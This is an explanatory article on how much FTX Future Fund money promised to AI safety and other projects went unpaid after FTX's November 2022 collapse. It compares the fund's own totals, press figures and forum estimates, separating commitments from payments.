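# How much Future Fund money for AI safety went unpaid when FTX collapsed

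## The Future Fund and the stages of a grant

The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic programme that made grants and investments meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, supplied most of its money. The fund opened in February 2022 and closed that November, when FTX collapsed. While it operated, it was one of the larger funders of AI safety, the field that tries to reduce the risks from advanced artificial intelligence.

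When FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, the fund had promised more than it had paid. Neither its staff nor the lawyers who took over FTX published a full account of the payments. The question is how much of the money the fund had promised to AI safety organisations, to individuals and to projects recommended by its outside grantmakers never reached them.

### Who financed and ran the fund

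The fund belonged to the FTX Foundation, the exchange's philanthropic arm. At the launch, the FTX Future Fund (2022) named Bankman-Fried as the foundation's main donor and three of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, as major contributors. The foundation also gave to causes such as animal welfare, which the Future Fund supported only when its staff saw an unusually good case that doing so would benefit the long-term future. The foundation's total giving therefore includes more than the fund's grants.

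Four people ran the fund at first. Nick Beckstead, the chief executive, had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with many of the same interests. The other three were Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Avital Balwit had joined by the end of June.

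The Future Fund opened on 28 February 2022, the date on its announcement, *Announcing the Future Fund* (FTX Future Fund, 2022). It closed when all five staff resigned in a joint statement. Sources differ by a day on when that happened, though the difference doesn't affect any sum of money. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) dated the resignation to Thursday 10 November, while a later Reuters story carried by MalaysiaNow (2023) put the announcement on 11 November, the day of the bankruptcy filing. Reynolds is probably right for American time zones, since that article was online shortly after 8 a.m. in New York on the 11th and already described the resignation as Thursday's news.

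### Three channels for grants

The fund gave money through an open call, grants its own staff found, and outside people it called regrantors. By the end of June, it had made 262 grants and investments in these three ways.

Anyone could apply to the open call through an online form between 28 February and 21 March 2022, and more than 1,700 applications came in. According to the FTX Future Fund's *Some clarifications on the Future Fund’s approach to grantmaking*, which Beckstead wrote in May, two people reviewed each application, and two or more specialists also reviewed most of the successful ones. The staff made the decisions and funded 69 applications, about 4%. The fund never held a second open call.

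Staff-led grants had no application window. Beckstead and his colleagues funded projects they had heard about and thought were good. These grants were few and often very large. The largest one described in the Future Fund's June update was $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which makes its own grants (FTX Future Fund, 2022).

In regranting, by contrast, the idea for a grant came from someone outside the fund. The staff gave more than 100 regrantors discretionary budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, for a trial that was to run until about October. A regrantor looked for a promising person or project, discussed the grant with them, and sent the fund a recommendation. Another group, the grant recommenders, could use a similar short form but had no budget. The staff screened each recommendation, mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved it within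 72 hours. Under the rules in FTX Future Fund's *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022), the fund was responsible for paying recipients. Regrantors were not employees and had no authority to speak for the fund, so their support for a grant, even in writing, was not yet a promise of money.

Grants from all three channels went through much the same internal process. Beckstead listed the steps for a typical grant: a staff member or regrantor recommended it, a staff member screened it for red flags, technical experts reviewed it if the subject required them, another staff member endorsed it, and it was signed off after a final independent review. For regrants, staff deferred more to the regrantor on merit and focused on what could go wrong.

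The staff decided on grants, but the money came from more than one outside source. When an applicant asked at the launch which legal entity would pay, Beckstead replied that it could be FTX Foundation Inc., the non-profit company, a board member's donor-advised fund (an account at a charity from which the donor proposes gifts), or another entity if the fund was investing in a business. University administrators asked the same question in the comments because they needed the payer's name and tax status for their files. One at the University of California, Irvine, said they had been unable to confirm that the foundation was a tax-exempt charity.

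Grant money sometimes came from an unexpected payer. 1Day Sooner, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, received $25,000 by wire from North Dimension Inc. in May 2022, its spokesperson told Bloomberg News (*Sam Bankman-Fried’s Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*). North Dimension was among the 130-odd companies in the FTX bankruptcy. In a 2023 lawsuit, lawyers for the debtors (the bankrupt FTX companies, which John J. Ray III ran after the collapse) alleged that the foundation drew its money directly from bank accounts that held customers' funds, Fortune (2023) reported. So a grant could pass every check that Beckstead described, and each later payment could still depend on the solvency of the exchange and its affiliates.

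### A grant of $300,000, step by step

A hypothetical example shows how one grant can produce several different figures. Suppose two researchers want to spend three years on methods for detecting deception in AI systems, at $100,000 a year. On 2 May 2022 a regrantor recommends a grant of $300,000, payable in three yearly instalments, but at this stage nobody owes the researchers any money.

On 5 May the fund's staff approve the grant and tell the researchers. The whole $300,000 is now *committed*, which means it has been promised to a named recipient, whether or not any money has moved. On 15 June the first $100,000 arrives in the researchers' account, and that amount is now *paid*. At the end of June the fund publishes its list of regrants, which shows the researchers' names and the full $300,000. The second instalment is due in June 2023 and the third in June 2024, but FTX files for bankruptcy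 in November 2022 and neither is paid.

| Date | Event | Committed | Paid | Still to come | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 May 2022 | Regrantor recommends the grant | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 5 May 2022 | Fund approves it and tells the researchers | $300,000 | $0 | $300,000 | $0 |
| 15 June 2022 | First instalment arrives | $300,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| 30 June 2022 | Fund lists the grant | $300,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
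| 11 November 2022 | FTX files for bankruptcy | $300,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| Later, if the estate recovers the first instalment | Researchers hand the money back | $300,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |

The *unpaid commitment* is the amount the fund had promised but not yet paid on the day of the filing, here $200,000. It differs from a missed payment because none of it was overdue. A recipient could truthfully say in October 2022 that the fund had always paid on time, and still lose two thirds of the grant in November.

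The listed figure also doesn't show how much went unpaid. The list would show $300,000 whether the fund had sent the whole grant in June, leaving nothing unpaid, or had approved it in late October and sent nothing before the filing, leaving all of it unpaid. The fund did pay at least one grant in full up front, a separate $350,000 grant that 1Day Sooner had received by the end of August. Without the payment schedule and the date of each transfer, the list gives only the most that could have gone unpaid on any one grant.

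The last row of the table concerns a *clawback*, a legal claim by a bankruptcy estate to recover money that the company paid out before it failed. The estate is the pool of assets from which a court repays creditors. *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022), by Open Philanthropy's managing counsel, describes the two main kinds of claim. One covers payments made in the 90 days before the filing, back to about 11 August 2022. The other is harder to prove and reaches back up to two years. The researchers' June payment would fall only within the longer period. If they had to return the $100,000, which they might already have spent on salaries, they would be left with none of the promised $300,000. The unpaid commitment would still be $200,000, because the other $100,000 was paid and its recovery is a separate loss.

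### Four things that people call lost FTX money

Unpaid commitments are one of four sums reported under this description. The other three can be large, and including them would change the answer considerably.

*Returned money* is money that a recipient later gave back to the estate, voluntarily or in a settlement. The debtors collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court, according to the court-appointed examiner, quoted in the forum post *FTX Examiner Report*. That figure covers donations from the whole FTX Group (the exchange, its sister trading firm Alameda Research and their affiliates), so the Future Fund's grantees account for only part of it. The grantees' total loss is the unpaid commitments plus their share of the returned money, but returned money isn't part of what the fund failed to pay, because the recipients had already received it.

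*Declined grants* never became losses. In July 2022 the fund offered $7.5 million to Our World in Data, a non-profit that publishes statistics on global problems, which turned it down after its own checks. MITRE, an American research organisation, decided not to finalise a $485,000 grant for work on biological weapons and asked the fund to remove the entry from its website. For a time, therefore, any total based on the published list would have included a grant that the recipient did not want. A reader of the launch announcement also asked why a $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship, visible on 31 August 2022, had later disappeared from the page. A missing entry could mean a refusal, a cancellation or a clerical correction, and each affects the total commitments differently.

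The largest figures are for money that was only *announced*, meaning it was publicly planned or available but had no named recipient. At its launch, the fund planned to distribute at least $100 million in 2022 and thought it could in principle manage $1 billion. It set aside more than $100 million for regrantors, but by mid-June the regrantors had used about $31 million, and more than half of them had made no grants. Losing the rest disappointed people who had hoped to apply to a regrantor that autumn, but the fund did not owe them that money.

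In the June update, the staff mentioned about $25 million of grants that they were "likely to make soon" but whose details they had not settled. Although they evidently had particular projects in mind, the money was not yet committed under the definitions above. Any part of it they later approved became committed on the day they told the recipient.

Some genuine commitments are hard to measure too. The fund promised "up to" $490,000 to the ML Safety Scholars Program, a summer course in machine learning and AI safety, and "up to" $250,000 to AI Impacts for a survey of AI researchers. If such a project cost less than the maximum, the fund never owed the difference. The totals also mix grants with investments, such as $1 million in the forecasting company Manifold Markets. Money sent to an intermediary like Longview counts as paid once the intermediary received it, even if it had not yet passed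 the money on.

### Why "revoked" is a loose word

In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and that there were probably "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". They had just left their jobs, so they were predicting what would happen to payments that somebody else would have had to make. They named no grants and gave no total. The statement contains no decision to withdraw grants by anyone with authority over them, so it doesn't support describing the grants that failed in November 2022 as revoked, as people sometimes do.

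Bankruptcy turns a funder's promise into a claim that competes with other claims. Open Philanthropy's counsel advised that a grantee with a binding agreement might count as an unsecured creditor, meaning someone owed money without collateral, and could ask the court for payment. Whether anything would be left for such creditors was quite unclear at the time. It was also unclear which grantees could claim against the estate, since that depended on which entity had made the promise, and FTX's representatives would not tell Reuters whether the foundation was part of the bankruptcy.

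Loosely calling a partly paid grant "revoked" can also inflate estimates of the loss, because readers may take the word to mean that none of the money was paid. An estimate based on that reading would count the two researchers' grant as a loss of $300,000, although a third of it had been in their bank account since June.

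## What the Future Fund itself published

The fund's staff approved every grant, so their figures are the best evidence of how much the fund had promised. They published a target in February 2022, a detailed breakdown at the end of June and a larger total as of 1 September, but none of these figures measures how much the fund had paid.

### The launch target

When it launched, the FTX Future Fund planned to give at least $100 million in 2022. Its staff thought they could manage $1 billion, but how close they came would depend on how many excellent opportunities they found.

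Even the smaller sum would have been a large increase in Bankman-Fried's giving. According to Blockworks' launch report, *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*, he had donated $50 million the year before. FTX itself had so far set aside a little over $18 million for charity, nearly half of it contributed by customers.

In the four months to the end of June, the fund made grants worth more than $100 million, enough to meet its target for money distributed if they had all been paid by then. But the staff may have planned to pay some of them over several years, and they never reported how much had reached recipients.

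### The June 2022 breakdown

Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, counted 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. They posted the update on the evening of 30 June, American time, though its regranting figures run only to mid-June. It divides the grants by channel and by size:

| Channel | Under $50,000 | $50,000 to $500,000 | $500,000 or more | All sizes |
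|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrants | 110 ($2M) | 47 ($7M) | 11 ($23M) | 168 ($31M) |
| Open call | 6 (under $1M) | 49 ($12M) | 14 ($15M) | 69 ($27M) |
| Staff-led | 3 (under $1M) | 6 ($2M) | 16 ($71M) | 25 ($73M) |
| All channels | 119 ($2M) | 102 ($20M) | 41 ($109M) | 262 ($132M) |

Because the staff rounded the amounts, some rows and columns don't add up exactly. They also gave two figures for the open call, $26 million in the summary and $27 million in the detailed section. The higher figure is probably right, because the open-call grants of $50,000 or more alone come to $27 million. It is also the only one compatible with a total of $132 million if the staff rounded every amount to the nearest million.

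The 41 grants of $500,000 or more made up 16% of the grants and 83% of the money. The 119 grants under $50,000 came to about $2 million, an average of roughly $17,000. Regrantors recommended nearly all of these, partly because the open call was meant for bigger projects. A reader of the launch announcement quoted a rule that the fund would not accept applications for less than $100,000. Many of the small grants went to individuals, including more than 20 university students who received $3,000 to $20,000 each for summer research and study, mostly in AI safety.

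The three largest grants and investments described in the update were $15 million to Longview Philanthropy; about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups; and $10 million to HelixNano, a company developing a Covid-19 vaccine. Together they made up about $39 million, or 30% of the total. One $5 million regrant, to Ought, which was building a research assistant based on a language model, made up about a sixth of the regranted money.

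Because of this concentration, any estimate of what went unpaid could change by up to $39 million depending on whether the fund had paid those three recipients in full by November, but by no more than about $2 million depending on what happened to all 119 small grants. Tracing every payment on the 221 grants below $500,000 would account for only about $22 million of the $132 million. Losing a small grant could still hurt a recipient as much as losing a large one, since a student who had turned down a summer job for a $10,000 grant might have had nothing to fall back on.

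The $132 million also includes investments. The staff did not give separate totals for grants and investments, but the investments in HelixNano and Manifold Markets alone come to $11 million. At its launch, the FTX Future Fund told a prospective applicant that it would want equity when it funded a for-profit organisation to do something profitable.

The $132 million didn't include about $25 million in grants that the staff expected to make soon. They didn't say which channels these grants belonged to. At least some were probably from the open call, because the Future Fund mentioned elsewhere in the update that its staff liked two applications and were waiting for more details on them.

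### What the September total includes

The last total the staff published was over $160 million in commitments as of 1 September 2022. No newer figure seems to have appeared before the collapse, since Fortune (2022) still used this one on 14 November.

Fortune wrote that the fund had "awarded" $160 million, but a charity can award a grant years before it finishes paying it. The same article described a grant to ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, from Building a Stronger Future, a separate Bankman-Fried charity. ProPublica was expecting instalments in April 2023 and April 2024, and both were on hold when the article was written.

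It is unclear whether the September figure of $160 million includes regrants. It could be the total for all three channels, since the June total of $132 million and the $25 million of likely grants add up to $157 million. If so, the fund approved most of the grants it was considering in June and little else over the summer.

In October 2022, the cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher reported a larger total in a short item, *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million*. According to ChainCatcher, which cited the fund's own information, the $160 million covered only grants and investments committed by the staff, and regrantors had committed another $50 million or more.

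ChainCatcher is a secondary source, but there are good reasons to believe it here. It reported over $50 million in regrants, compared with $31 million in the June update, so its source was evidently more recent. The fund also had separate web pages for grants and regrants from the end of June. A reader who had studied the grants page understood it to contain only open-call and staff-led grants, and asked the staff about one grant, to Michael Robkin, that appeared under neither heading. The staff had mentioned Robkin in June among the biosecurity projects funded through the open call, so the grant was probably mislabelled rather than a regrant on the wrong page.

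The larger total also implies a believable rate of grantmaking. Excluding regrants, the June figure of about $100 million would have had to rise to $160 million by September. Regrants would have risen by about $19 million over the same summer. Together, the fund would have committed about $78 million in July and August, or $39 million a month, which is only somewhat faster than the $33 million a month between its launch and the end of June.

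The $160 million therefore probably includes investments and excludes regrants. The fund had committed at least $210 million by 1 September, so an estimate that starts from $160 million leaves out about $50 million. The omission could be especially serious for AI safety, because regrantors were responsible for 60 of the 76 grants that staff had classed as artificial intelligence by June.

### Regranting budgets and essay prizes

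The largest sum that the FTX Future Fund announced without naming recipients was its regranting budget of over $100 million. In February, the fund offered an initial group of 21 regrantors budgets, typically between $250,000 and a few million dollars, to spend within about six months. It expanded the programme in April.

A regrantor's budget limited how much that person could recommend, and the staff still had to approve each grant. By June, some very active regrantors had spent their whole budgets and received more. The fund had agreed to pay regrantors for their work, based on the volume and quality of their grants, but this pay was separate from the money for recipients.

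If ChainCatcher's figures are right, about half of the $100 million was still unspent on 1 September. Counting the whole budget as a commitment would therefore add roughly $50 million that was not owed to any project. The FTX Future Fund's June update gave both September and October as the end of the trial, after which the staff would decide whether to continue. By the time FTX failed in November, a regrantor could not have assumed that an unspent budget was still available.

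The fund's essay prizes on AI had no recipients either when the staff announced them. Entrants tried to change the staff's minds about questions such as how likely it was that people would lose control of advanced AI and humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential as a result. Beckstead explained in *All of Nick_Beckstead's Comments + Replies* that only new posts were eligible and that the outcome depended on how far an essay changed the fund's probability estimates.

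The advertised contest prizes don't count as unpaid commitments, because the Future Fund would have owed the money only once it had chosen a winner. It might never have chosen one. When Beckstead asked readers what might prevent the contest from attracting an essay that changed the fund's mind, several replied that the rules were too narrow or that three months was too short. Even an excellent essay could have won nothing. People who had spent weeks on an entry still had reason to be upset when the fund collapsed.

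Grants to run other people's contests did count as commitments, because the FTX Future Fund had promised the money to particular projects, even though nobody knew who would win. In June, it listed $900,000 for the Effective Ideas Blog Prize and $50,000 for the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to find neural networks that would suddenly change their behaviour under hidden conditions.

### Gaps in the public lists

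The fund's website listed individual grants, but the lists were incomplete. The staff introduced them in June as covering "all of our public grants and investments so far", which implies there were others they had not made public. They did not say how many others there were or how much they were worth.

By 21 December 2022, after the collapse, the database was no longer at its old address. *How can I access information about FTX Fund grants* (Smith, 2022) links to archived copies of the regrants page from 24 October and the grants page from 1 November. Smith had expected more grants and asked whether the lists were complete.

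Some entries were too high or should not have been included. The June update lists a biosecurity project from the open call by MITRE, a research organisation that later decided not to finalise its grant, so the staff had evidently counted at least one grant before the recipient had completed the agreement. The total for 1 September may or may not include the $470,000 entry for Charity Entrepreneurship, which the staff later removed from the grants page. Both amounts are small compared with $160 million.

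The lack of payment dates is a much bigger gap. In the June update, the staff wrote that they had "made" or "funded" grants, which could mean that they had promised the money or transferred it. Some project descriptions hint at when the money was due. The fund awarded $1 million to the Federation of American Scientists for a researcher and an assistant to work on immigration and AI policy for three years, and some of that money may have been due in 2023 or later. Students needed money for summer research before November, so the fund had presumably paid most of those grants.

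These clues are weak, because the fund sometimes paid a whole grant up front, as it did for 1Day Sooner. The description of the Federation of American Scientists' grant fits two possibilities equally well: full payment up front, which would have left nothing unpaid in November, or equal yearly instalments beginning in 2022, which would have left about $667,000 unpaid.

There is also no published total for the ten weeks between 1 September and the bankruptcy, when the fund could have promised a good deal more. At half the summer's estimated rate of $39 million a month, it would have added about $45 million. That is an illustration, not an estimate, since the regranting trial was ending and the staff may have slowed down. Late grants are especially important for the shortfall because the fund had the least time to pay them.

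### The resignation statement

Beckstead and his colleagues on the Future Fund staff addressed unpaid grants directly only once, in a statement on 10 November. They wrote that they expected many commitments to go unpaid, gave grantees an email address, and offered to answer questions in their personal capacities. They published no total, so the figure of $90 million unpaid that later circulated online did not come from them.

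## What journalists and forum users reported about payments

Bloomberg News reported an estimate that $90 million went unpaid, citing one anonymous person. A month before the collapse, The New York Times had given the same figure for money the fund had already given away. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site where the fund's staff posted updates, several people tried to combine these figures with the fund's own totals. Their answers differed mainly because it was unclear which figures were for money promised and which were for money paid.

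### The $90 million that Bloomberg reported as unpaid

On 30 November 2022, almost three weeks after the bankruptcy filing, Bloomberg News reported that recipients would never get about $90 million of the grants the Future Fund had promised. It cited an anonymous "person familiar with the matter", who also said that millions of dollars in grant money had come from an FTX subsidiary that was now bankrupt. According to the source, the fund's online list of grants was incomplete because staff updated it only quarterly and the next update was due.

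Bloomberg's source knew the update schedule, so they had probably worked at the fund or dealt closely with its staff. That makes the estimate more credible than an outsider's guess, but the source may have been recalling a rough total rather than reading from a ledger. Bloomberg cited no second source and did not break the figure down by cause or recipient. It also did not report the fund's total commitments, so readers could not tell whether $90 million was a third of what the fund had promised or most of it.

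The person may or may not have counted the fund's investments in companies as "grants". The $90 million presumably includes promises made after 1 September, the date of the fund's last public total, since those were also outstanding in November. If so, it is a better guide to the shortfall than any estimate based on the September total alone.

### The $90 million that the Times reported as given away

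The other figure appeared on 8 October 2022 in *How a Scottish Moral Philosopher Got Elon Musk's Number*, Nicholas Kulish's New York Times article about MacAskill and the growth of effective altruism. Kulish wrote that the FTX Foundation had given away $140 million, $90 million of it through the Future Fund.

In November, the Times attributed both numbers to the foundation and said it was unclear how much had reached recipients and how much the foundation had earmarked for instalments over several years. The money described as "given away" may therefore include grants that had not been fully paid.

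The date suggests that the $90 million measured payments. A commitments total of $90 million would have been badly out of date by October, since the fund had already published a higher one in June. At the fund's average pace between its launch and the end of June, commitments would have passed $90 million in late May. Payments could easily have stood at $90 million in October. The foundation might still have given the Times an old number, but payments are the more natural reading.

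On that reading, the Times figure is the money recipients had received by early October, and Bloomberg's is the money they were still owed when FTX failed. The two figures probably match by coincidence. Somebody may have confused them and passed on the amount paid as the amount unpaid, but Bloomberg's article shows no sign of this. Its number came from a private source, not from the foundation's earlier statement.

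### The Associated Press figure of $190 million

A third press total covers more organisations. In *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried’s ‘effective altruism’ mindset for FTX troubles*, Beaty and Gamboa (2022) reported for the Associated Press on 14 November that the FTX Foundation and related non-profits said they had donated $190 million. Bankman-Fried and other senior FTX executives had provided most of these organisations' money. Beaty and Gamboa did not say how much of the total had gone through the Future Fund.

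It is also unclear whether "donated" meant paid here. They described a $5 million grant that Building a Stronger Future had promised to ProPublica, which had received a third of it. If the $190 million figure included the full grant, it overstated payments by about $3.3 million from that alone.

A few days later, PYMNTS, a news site about the payments industry, used the same total in *Bankman-Fried's Grand Charitable Announcements Don't Turn Into Grants*. The article compared the "reported $190 million" with Bankman-Fried's grand promises and treated it as the amount he had actually contributed. A forum user later calculated that the Future Fund's pledges came to $190 million, but that figure is unrelated and comes from a different calculation, described below.

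### How promises came to be reported as spending

The fund's June total of $132 million counted commitments, but some later accounts presented it as spending. In 2023, Reuters reported on academics who had lost promised grants. The American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of the story described the $132 million as money the fund "had spent" by June 2022. The summary also gave the June update's count of 262 grants and investments, so the total is clearly the same. The fund's staff had described the grants as "made", which may have encouraged the misreading.

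Longterm Wiki, a reference site, changed the figure again in its summary of PYMNTS's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding*. According to that summary, the fund had distributed $132 million across 262 grants to university researchers. ABI's summary gives a little over $13 million for all university-linked research projects, so Longterm Wiki overstates the universities' share about tenfold. It also treats promised money as paid.

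Something similar happened to the September total of $160 million, which was the Future Fund's own total and measured commitments. In Fortune, Kahn's *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (2022) called it money "awarded". Six days later, Sempere's *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* (2022) cited Forbes for the claim that the FTX Foundation had "given out" $160 million by September. That claim names the wrong organisation and describes commitments as payments.

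The mistake about the organisation affected Sempere's next step, which was to guess that 50% to 80% of the money, or $80 million to $128 million, had gone to causes concerned with the long-term future. That reduction makes sense for the whole foundation, which had a wider range of causes, but much less for the Future Fund.

No journalist seems to have called the $132 million or the $160 million a loss, but some accounts came close. Beckstead and colleagues had written that the fund would probably be unable to honour "many committed grants". Beaty and Gamboa dropped the word "many" and paraphrased this as a warning that the fund was unlikely to pay out promised money. A reader who saw $160 million in commitments on the fund's website could easily have concluded that all of it was lost.

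Longterm Wiki's summary of the resignation statement puts the grants that the fund was not expected to honour at "hundreds of millions of dollars", although Beckstead and his colleagues gave no total. Even if commitments had reached $210 million, as the news site ChainCatcher reported, that figure could be right only if nearly every grant had gone unpaid. The fund had paid some, including 1Day Sooner's.

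### Totals from the Effective Altruism Forum

Forum users had the same public figures as the journalists, and they were often more careful to separate promises from payments. The most exact-looking number came from Marcus Abramovitch. In a reply on 22 December 2022 to Smith's question about where to find the fund's grants, Abramovitch first put the total at around $100 million, then about four hours later posted a calculated total of $132,745,920 and called it the "official number".

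This total adds up the amounts on the public lists, so it measures promises. It also seems to leave out a good deal. Smith had linked to copies of the lists from late October and early November, yet Abramovitch's total is almost the same as the total the staff published in June, possibly because the staff had added little to the lists since then. Greg Colbourn, another forum user, found a total of $32 million on the regrants page in November, compared with $31 million in the June update. ChainCatcher put regrants at over $50 million. This fits what Bloomberg's source said about the overdue update.

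Abramovitch did not say which pages the calculation covered. If it covered both grants and regrants, the total was about $77 million less than ChainCatcher's $210 million. Abramovitch was "pretty sure" that the lists contained all the grants, but Smith suspected there were more.

Douglas Knight was the only forum user in these discussions to estimate commitments, payments and the shortfall together, in a comment on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Who's at fault for FTX's wrongdoing* (2022). Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, had argued that effective altruists should not blame themselves for the fraud. One of his points was that FTX had spent more on naming rights for an e-sports team, a deal worth $210 million, than it had donated to effective altruism, which he put at $140 million.

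A user called Jason objected that this might compare planned spending with actual payments, because much of the naming-rights money was probably due in later years. He argued that the amount already paid was what mattered to FTX's victims. Yudkowsky replied that this was a "fair point".

Colbourn asked where the $140 million came from. Knight at first took it for the Future Fund's commitments in June, then returned weeks later with the passage from the Times as a more likely source. Knight now suspected that the Times figures were for money delivered, and offered a guess for the whole fund:

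- it had pledged $190 million, made up of $160 million directly and $30 million through regranting;
- it had delivered $100 million;
- it had failed to deliver $90 million.

Knight most likely took the $90 million unpaid from Bloomberg's estimate and subtracted it from $190 million to get the amount delivered, so the guess doesn't independently confirm the shortfall. The unpaid amount is the same in both, and Knight added the guess weeks after the original comment of 17 November, when Bloomberg had probably already published its estimate.

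### How the committed, paid and unpaid amounts fit together

The weakest step in Knight's estimate is adding $30 million for regrants. The June total of $132 million already included regrants. If the September total of $160 million did too, Knight counted them twice, and the fund had committed only $160 million by then. If ChainCatcher was right that the September total excluded regrants, Knight added too little, because regrants had grown to over $50 million.

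Subtracting Bloomberg's $90 million from each possible total gives the amount paid:

| Total committed | Basis for the total | Unpaid (Bloomberg) | Paid | Share unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $160M | September total, if it included regrants | $90M | $70M | 56% |
| $180M | The two press figures of $90M added together | $90M | $90M | 50% |
| $190M | Knight's guess | $90M | $100M | 47% |
| $210M | ChainCatcher's total, including regrants | $90M | $120M | 43% |

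If the Times figure was for payments, it conflicts with the first row, since the fund could not have paid $90 million by October and only $70 million by November. The two are consistent if the fund promised at least another $20 million after 1 September, which would have raised its commitments from $160 million to at least $180 million by the day of the bankruptcy. The fund had been approving grants quickly enough earlier in the year to do that in ten weeks.

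A total of $180 million fits both press figures exactly, but only if the fund paid nothing between the foundation's statement to the Times and the bankruptcy. Any payments in those weeks raise the total. If *x* is the amount paid in that period, then:

total committed = $90 million paid by October + *x* + $90 million unpaid = $180 million + *x*

The fund had taken a little over seven months to pay the first $90 million, a rate of roughly $12 million a month. At that rate it would have paid about $14 million more in the five weeks before the bankruptcy, for a total of about $194 million. That is close to Knight's $190 million, though this may be a coincidence.

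ChainCatcher's $210 million is harder to reconcile with the figures from Bloomberg's source and the Times. The fund would have had to pay $30 million in five weeks, about twice its average rate, and even more if it approved new grants after 1 September. But the figures may not cover the same things. The $210 million included at least $11 million of investments, and it may have included the $8 million that Our World in Data and MITRE turned down. Bloomberg's source and the Times may have counted only grants that recipients had accepted. Without those items, ChainCatcher's total would be about $191 million, and the fund would have needed to pay only $11 million in the final weeks. The foundation's number may also have been some weeks old when the Times printed it, which would have left more time for the remaining payments.

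Every row of the table is based on Bloomberg's source, so these calculations can't show that the source was right. The Times figure allows a rough check without relying on it. If the fund had paid $90 million by early October and had committed between $160 million and $210 million by 1 September, between $70 million and $120 million was still unpaid. Later payments would lower that range and later promises would raise it. Bloomberg's estimate of $90 million unpaid falls within the range, which gives it some support, provided that "given away" meant paid.

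If the Times figure was an old total for commitments, this check fails and the estimate of $90 million unpaid depends on one anonymous person's account. The fund still could not have left more unpaid than the public totals show it had promised, but those totals set no useful lower limit.

### Why nobody settled the question

On 13 November, Linda Linsefors asked the fund's former staff, under their resignation statement, how much committed money would go unpaid and how it was divided among causes. Two days later, Zeke Faux, a journalist who had profiled Bankman-Fried for Bloomberg, asked them how much the fund had paid out, noting that its website listed $160 million in committed grants.

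A user called Aleks_K replied to Faux that the staff should know but "probably are not allowed to share it". This was a guess about their legal position, and the staff neither confirmed it nor published a figure in the discussion. According to Kahn, neither Beckstead nor the fund's advisers returned Fortune's requests for comment.

Outsiders also could not work out the payments from the fund's balance. Bankman-Fried had told the Times in October that he had no endowment and that his giving was "more of a pay-as-we-go thing", because too little of his wealth was in cash. A fall in an endowment's assets would have given some indication of how much had been paid out. Aleks_K noted that grants had come from "all kinds of sources", so an outsider would have needed the records of every company and charitable account that had sent money on the fund's behalf.

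Aleks_K suggested that someone instead contact every named grantee and add up what they had received, perhaps starting with the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview Philanthropy, which had two of the largest grants. Aleks_K noted that the difficulty would be finding someone all the grantees trusted with their details. Recipients who feared clawbacks also had a reason to keep quiet.

Nobody seems to have published a survey of how much grant recipients were paid. Bloomberg News came closest. Its reporters tried to contact each of the roughly 200 recipients on the fund's website, but many declined to talk or did not reply, and Bloomberg published no total from the answers. The Associated Press approached some of the largest grantees, including the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview, but published no payment figures from them. A survey of only the few dozen largest recipients would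 still have been useful, because their answers would have covered most of the money.

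## What the grant lists show about AI safety

By the end of June 2022, the Future Fund had committed about $20 million to projects that its staff classed as artificial intelligence. Two later counts put its AI safety commitments at $30 million and $32 million. The total rises to about $40 million if it includes projects that only partly concerned AI and two organisations that supported AI researchers among others.

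### The staff's artificial intelligence category

In its June update, the FTX Future Fund sorted all 262 grants and investments by subject. Artificial intelligence had the most, with 76, but ranked third in dollars, behind effective altruism ($34 million) and biorisk and recovery from catastrophe ($30 million). AI made up 29% of the grants and investments but 15% of the money. The average AI grant was about $263,000, roughly half the average for the whole fund.

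The staff also gave the figures for each channel:

| Channel | AI grants | AI money | Share of the channel's grants | Share of the channel's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrants | 60 | $11M | 36% | 35% |
| Open call | 15 | $5M | 22% | 19% |
| Staff-led | 1 | $5M | 4% | 7% |
| All channels | 76 | $20M | 29% | 15% |

The three amounts add up to $21 million because the staff rounded them.

Regrantors were much keener on AI than the staff were, or at least found more AI projects to fund. They put more than a third of their money into AI, whereas only one of the 25 staff-led projects was in that category. Staff-led projects made up over half of the fund's total, and most of that money went to effective altruism organisations, vaccine and other biosecurity work, and Longview Philanthropy. AI's share of the total was therefore low, even though it was the regrantors' favourite subject.

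### The unnamed $5 million grant

The one staff-led AI grant made up about a quarter of the AI money, but the staff did not name the recipient. In their June update, they described "five of our largest" staff-led grants and investments, the smallest of which was $2 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong. They left out the AI grant, although it was more than twice that size.

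Two other $5 million grants are easy to confuse with it. The grant to Ought was a regrant, so the staff counted it in a different row. The grant to the Atlas Fellowship was staff-led, but it paid for scholarships and a summer programme for talented high school students. The staff almost certainly filed it under "Empowering Exceptional People", a category with three staff-led grants worth $5 million in total.

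The most likely recipient is the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023), the debtors told the bankruptcy court that FTX had transferred at least $6.5 million to the centre in 2022. The fund's public lists did not include the centre as of 27 July 2022, which is consistent with the staff choosing not to publicise a grant to it.

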